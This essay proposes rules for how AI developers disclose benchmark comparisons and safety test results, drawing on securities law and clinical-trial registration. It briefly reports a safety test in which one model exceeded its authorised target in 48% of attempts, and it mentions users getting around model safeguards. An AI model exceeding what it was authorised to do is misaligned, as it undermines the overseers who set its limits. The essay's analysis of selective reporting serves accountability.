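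In the United States, a mandate would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Courts have rejected some requirements that went further. In 2015, a federal appeals court reaffirmed that the SEC could not make companies describe their products as not "conflict free", a term for products without minerals that finance war in and around the Congo. In 2024, another appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle categories of content such as hate speech.

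A rule requiring developers to state the harness, the number of attempts and the source of a rival's score looks closer to what *Zauderer* allows. A rule requiring them to call a model "dangerous", or to name the rival that a regulator considers best, would be easier to challenge because it requires a disputed judgement. The safest rule would apply only when a developer makes a comparison, because the required facts would then correct a claim that might otherwise mislead. It would not cover developers that publish no comparison.

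### Proposals modelled on finance

In a report on AI accountability, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, looked at how finance handles similar problems. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) describes a system in which a private body writes the accounting standards, independent auditors check companies against them, a separate board inspects the auditors, and the SEC oversees both the standard-setter and the board.

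NTIA drew several ideas for AI from public comments. The government could set up a board to train auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. Every year, listed companies that develop or use AI could assess their own controls over risk management and disclosure, and an auditor would have to attest to the assessment. Auditors could also publish the terms of their engagement and their methods, because AI audits can cover many different questions. NTIA also lists a federal regulator with authority across industries.

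None of these ideas would make a developer name a comparator, but the annual check on controls could make other rules enforceable. An auditor can check whether the company recorded every run and whether the announcement matches the records without knowing whether the benchmark measures intelligence. Judging whether a comparison is fair would be harder, because AI has no equivalent of accounting standards.

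*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes a plan based on the SEC's 2023 rule on cyberattacks. The SEC would first explain which AI activities and risks matter to investors. Companies would report serious AI incidents on Form 8-K, usually due within four business days of an important event, and describe how they use, test and oversee AI in their annual report, Form 10-K. An incident could be a faulty model that misprices loans, or the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on. The SEC would also keep prosecuting companies that exaggerate their use of AI.

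Strauss and colleagues also want to make large private companies report. Before the 2012 JOBS Act, a company had to register with the SEC once it had 500 shareholders. The act raised that limit to 2,000, or 500 who do not qualify as wealthy or expert investors. They would tighten these limits, for example by requiring registration once a company has raised $1 billion privately. This matters less for Anthropic now that it has sold shares to the public, but it would still affect developers that remain private.

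They found that companies mostly use Form 8-K for good news about AI. They collected 7,856 filings from November 2022 to September 2025 and used an AI model to classify the tone of those with enough text. About two thirds of these were positive and 18% were negative. This suggests that a general duty to report important events won't produce a balanced picture of AI risks. It doesn't prove that companies hid bad news, because many filings announce contracts, which are naturally positive.

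The plan deliberately ties disclosure to effects on a company's operations, customers or finances, rather than to "abstract capabilities". A developer could follow it completely and still compare its model with a rival run on a weaker harness. The plan comes closer to requiring a comparator for incident reports. When deciding whether to report an incident, companies would look for significant departures from their own past figures, such as the rate at which users get around a model's safeguards, but they could keep those figures private.

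*AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) says that AI "needs a prospectus". Anthropic's prospectus gave investors much better financial information, but it claimed that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions without defining a contribution. Securities law penalizes misleading claims but doesn't specify how to make a comparison clear. Strauss and O'Reilly's plan would therefore work best alongside more specific rules about test results.

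### Six possible rules

| Rule | Selection it stops | Selection it leaves | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every benchmark run | Hiding that a test took place | Avoiding tests the model would probably fail | An auditor with access to the company's computing records |
| Keep a comparator for a set period or explain the change | Quietly dropping a test or rival after a bad result | A flattering first choice | Anyone with a copy of the earlier announcement |
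| Reconcile the headline result to standard conditions | Presenting the effect of a better harness or more attempts as a better model | The choice of benchmark | The organisation that sets the standard conditions |
| Register tests and targets beforehand | Choosing tests and targets after seeing the scores | Testing in secret before registering | A public registry with dated entries |
| File sensitive results confidentially | Keeping a dangerous result from everyone outside the company | A reassuring public summary | A regulator or government safety institute |
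| Have a third party run the tests | Reporting only the best run, or testing rivals carelessly | The choice of tester and of which model to submit | Other testers who repeat the runs |

To list every benchmark run, a developer needs a definition of a run. It may test hundreds of saved versions of a model during training, and a list of all those tests would make the useful information hard to find. The duty to report runs could begin when the developer selects its candidates for release. For each benchmark, the developer would state how many candidates it tested and how many times. Under this rule, a reader of Meta's Chatbot Arena score would have seen that it came from one of many variants.

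A duty to explain changes should cover revisions to a published announcement as well as changes between models. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of Astra and found that several figures had changed within hours. The listed rate at which Astra made things up on one test fell from 4.2% to 2%, then returned to 4.2%. The score OpenAI listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a set of very hard mathematics problems went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI's table has since returned to 87.8%.

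OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes so the figures would reflect its best estimate of the models' performance. Some changes also helped Anthropic, whose scores on a healthcare test rose. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, considers late changes normal because model versions and test settings often shift in the last days before a launch. But he wants companies that revise a score to report what changed in the assessment. A dated line under the table would be enough, and readers would not need an archive to find out that a rival's score had moved by almost ten points.

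Reconciliation raises the question of whether the standard conditions are fair. OpenAI recommends comparing models with the memory settings it uses in its own products, which is a good reason to publish a second score with those settings. Astra's best run with them cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for its best run on the Standard harness, so a customer who saw only the standard result would underestimate the model and overestimate its cost.

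Confidential filing suits results that could help an attacker, and the EU already requires some of it. But the public has to trust the regulator to understand the results and act on them. A regulator could make this easier by publicly confirming that a developer has filed results for every test it registered and that its public summary does not contradict them.

Third-party testing relies on the tester being independent. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, and apparently told Epoch not to reveal this until OpenAI launched its model o3. o3 scored just over 25% at launch, while Epoch had reported less than 2% for earlier models. Readers needed to know about the funding to decide how far to trust the score, although the funding doesn't show that the score was wrong.

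ARC Prize also accepts money from AI companies, but it names its donors and bars staff with a personal interest in a company from decisions about that company's results. It publishes results within 30 days and does not let sponsors delay them, but for an unreleased model the 30 days begin when the developer releases it. A developer could in principle have several versions tested and release the one that did best, and the policy would not require ARC Prize to publish the other results. ARC Prize discourages this by refusing to let developers use its tests for repeated tuning, but a public count of the versions tested would be a better safeguard.

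### What registration achieved in medicine

Clinical trials provide the best evidence on whether registration works. Researchers name a primary outcome, the main measure of whether a treatment works, such as deaths within a year. Replacing it later with a measure that gave a better result is called outcome switching. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures five outcomes, each with an independent 5% chance of looking statistically significant by luck. Researchers who choose the primary outcome after seeing the results can make the drug appear to work in about 23% of such trials (1 − 0.95⁵), rather than 5%.

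Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before the first patient enrols. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration began for these studies, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later.

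The drop is large, as we would expect if researchers could no longer choose the outcome afterwards. But the study compared results over time and was not an experiment, and improvements in ordinary care may also have made it harder for new drugs to do better. Registration probably explains some of the difference, but the study can't show how much.

Other studies show how researchers can get around registration. Mathieu and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, examined 323 published trials. Only 147 were adequately registered, with a clear primary outcome entered before the trial ended. Of these, 46 (31%) reported a different primary outcome from the registered one. Mathieu and colleagues could assess the effect of the change in 23 cases, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result.

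Journals did not always correct outcome switching when somebody pointed it out. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against the outcomes their researchers had specified in advance. They found discrepancies that needed correction in 58 trials and wrote to the journals about each one, but the journals published only 23 of the letters. A registry exposes switching only if somebody compares its entries with the published results, and it also needs a penalty for researchers who ignore it.

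Registration would be easier to evade in AI than in medicine because benchmarks are much faster than clinical trials. A heart-disease trial takes years, so researchers who register before the first patient enrols cannot know the result. A developer can run many benchmarks in an afternoon and then register only those with the best scores. Registration would therefore work best for tests whose questions the developer has never seen, or for slow and expensive studies such as laboratory trials with human participants.

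For ordinary capability claims, the most useful first steps would be to list the tests run on release candidates and to reconcile headline results with results under standard conditions, where such conditions exist. Neither step requires developers to reveal how they train a model, and a reconciliation usually needs only a few extra runs per benchmark. Safety claims justify stronger rules, including registered thresholds and confidential filing, because omitting a result could hide a serious danger that customers cannot discover.

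### A release table and a safety claim, rewritten

Imagine that a developer releases Model B, the successor to Model A, and compares both with a competitor's Model C. The ARC-AGI-3 figures below are the real scores of Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and everything else is invented. The original announcement contains this table:

| Benchmark | Model B | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 7.8% | 30.2% |
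| Programming test | 75.1% | 66.0% | 74.0% |

Under the rules, the developer would publish something like this:

| Benchmark and test conditions | Registered target | Model B | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness, best effort level | 60%, met | 62.7% | 7.8% | 30.2% (high effort only) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness, best effort level | None | 99.9% | No result | No result |
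| Programming test, 477 of 500 tasks | 78%, missed | 75.1% | 66.0% | No result |
| Programming test, all 500 tasks | None | 71.6% to 76.2% | 63.0% to 67.6% | 74.0% |
| Long-document test, all 200 tasks | 70%, missed | 68.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% |

Model B still has a large lead on ARC-AGI-3, but its one-point lead in programming has disappeared, because the 23 missing tasks could put its score above or below Model C's. The original table left out the long-document test, on which Model B did worse than its predecessor. That test has only 200 tasks, so the two-point drop could easily be chance, and the developer should add margins of error to discourage readers from making too much of it. The developer would also state below the table how many release candidates it tested and where it got Model C's scores.

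The developer would also reconcile its 99.9% with the standard result:

| Step | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| **Headline result: Provider Adapter harness, high effort** | **99.9%** |
| Change from high to max effort | −1.3 points |
| Provider Adapter harness, max effort | 98.6% |
| Change to the Standard harness | −35.9 points |
| **Standard harness, max effort** | **62.7%** |

The size of each step depends on the order. If the developer changes the harness first, the score falls by 45.1 points to 54.8%, and the move to max effort then adds 7.9 points. Both orders end at 62.7%, but the harness seems to matter more when it is changed first. Financial reconciliations rarely have this problem, because removing the cost of a lawsuit changes profit by the same amount whatever else the company removes. A rule for AI should therefore fix the order or require results for both orders. It should also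 require developers to report the number of runs, since ARC Prize ran each setting once and the 1.3-point step could be noise.

Safety claims need the same detail. OpenAI reports that Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a test where Sol did so 48% of the time. The announcement gives the comparator but not the number of attempts or the rate OpenAI would consider acceptable. If Astra made 50 independent attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 6% (the upper 95% confidence limit). With 1,000 attempts, that limit would be about 0.3%.

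The choice of control group can change the conclusion of a safety claim entirely. Suppose the developer of Model B writes: "In a controlled trial, Model B did not significantly increase people's ability to make a biological weapon." A version that names the threshold and the control groups might read:

> We asked people with a science degree but no laboratory experience to do a task that resembles making a dangerous virus but uses a harmless one. Before the trial, we registered a commitment to add safeguards unless the results ruled out an increase in the success rate of more than five percentage points over the internet alone. With the internet and Model B, without its safeguards, 16 of 200 people succeeded (8%), compared with 6 of 200 (3%) with the internet alone and 12 of 200 (6%) with the internet and AI models already on sale. The increase from Model B over the internet alone was five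 points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 9.4. We cannot rule out that Model B exceeds our five-point threshold, so we are adding safeguards.

The original sentence is accurate if the control group had access to existing models, because the increase is then two points, with an interval from −3.0 to 7.0. Compared with a control group that had only the internet, the increase is statistically significant, and by the developer's threshold Model B needs more safeguards.
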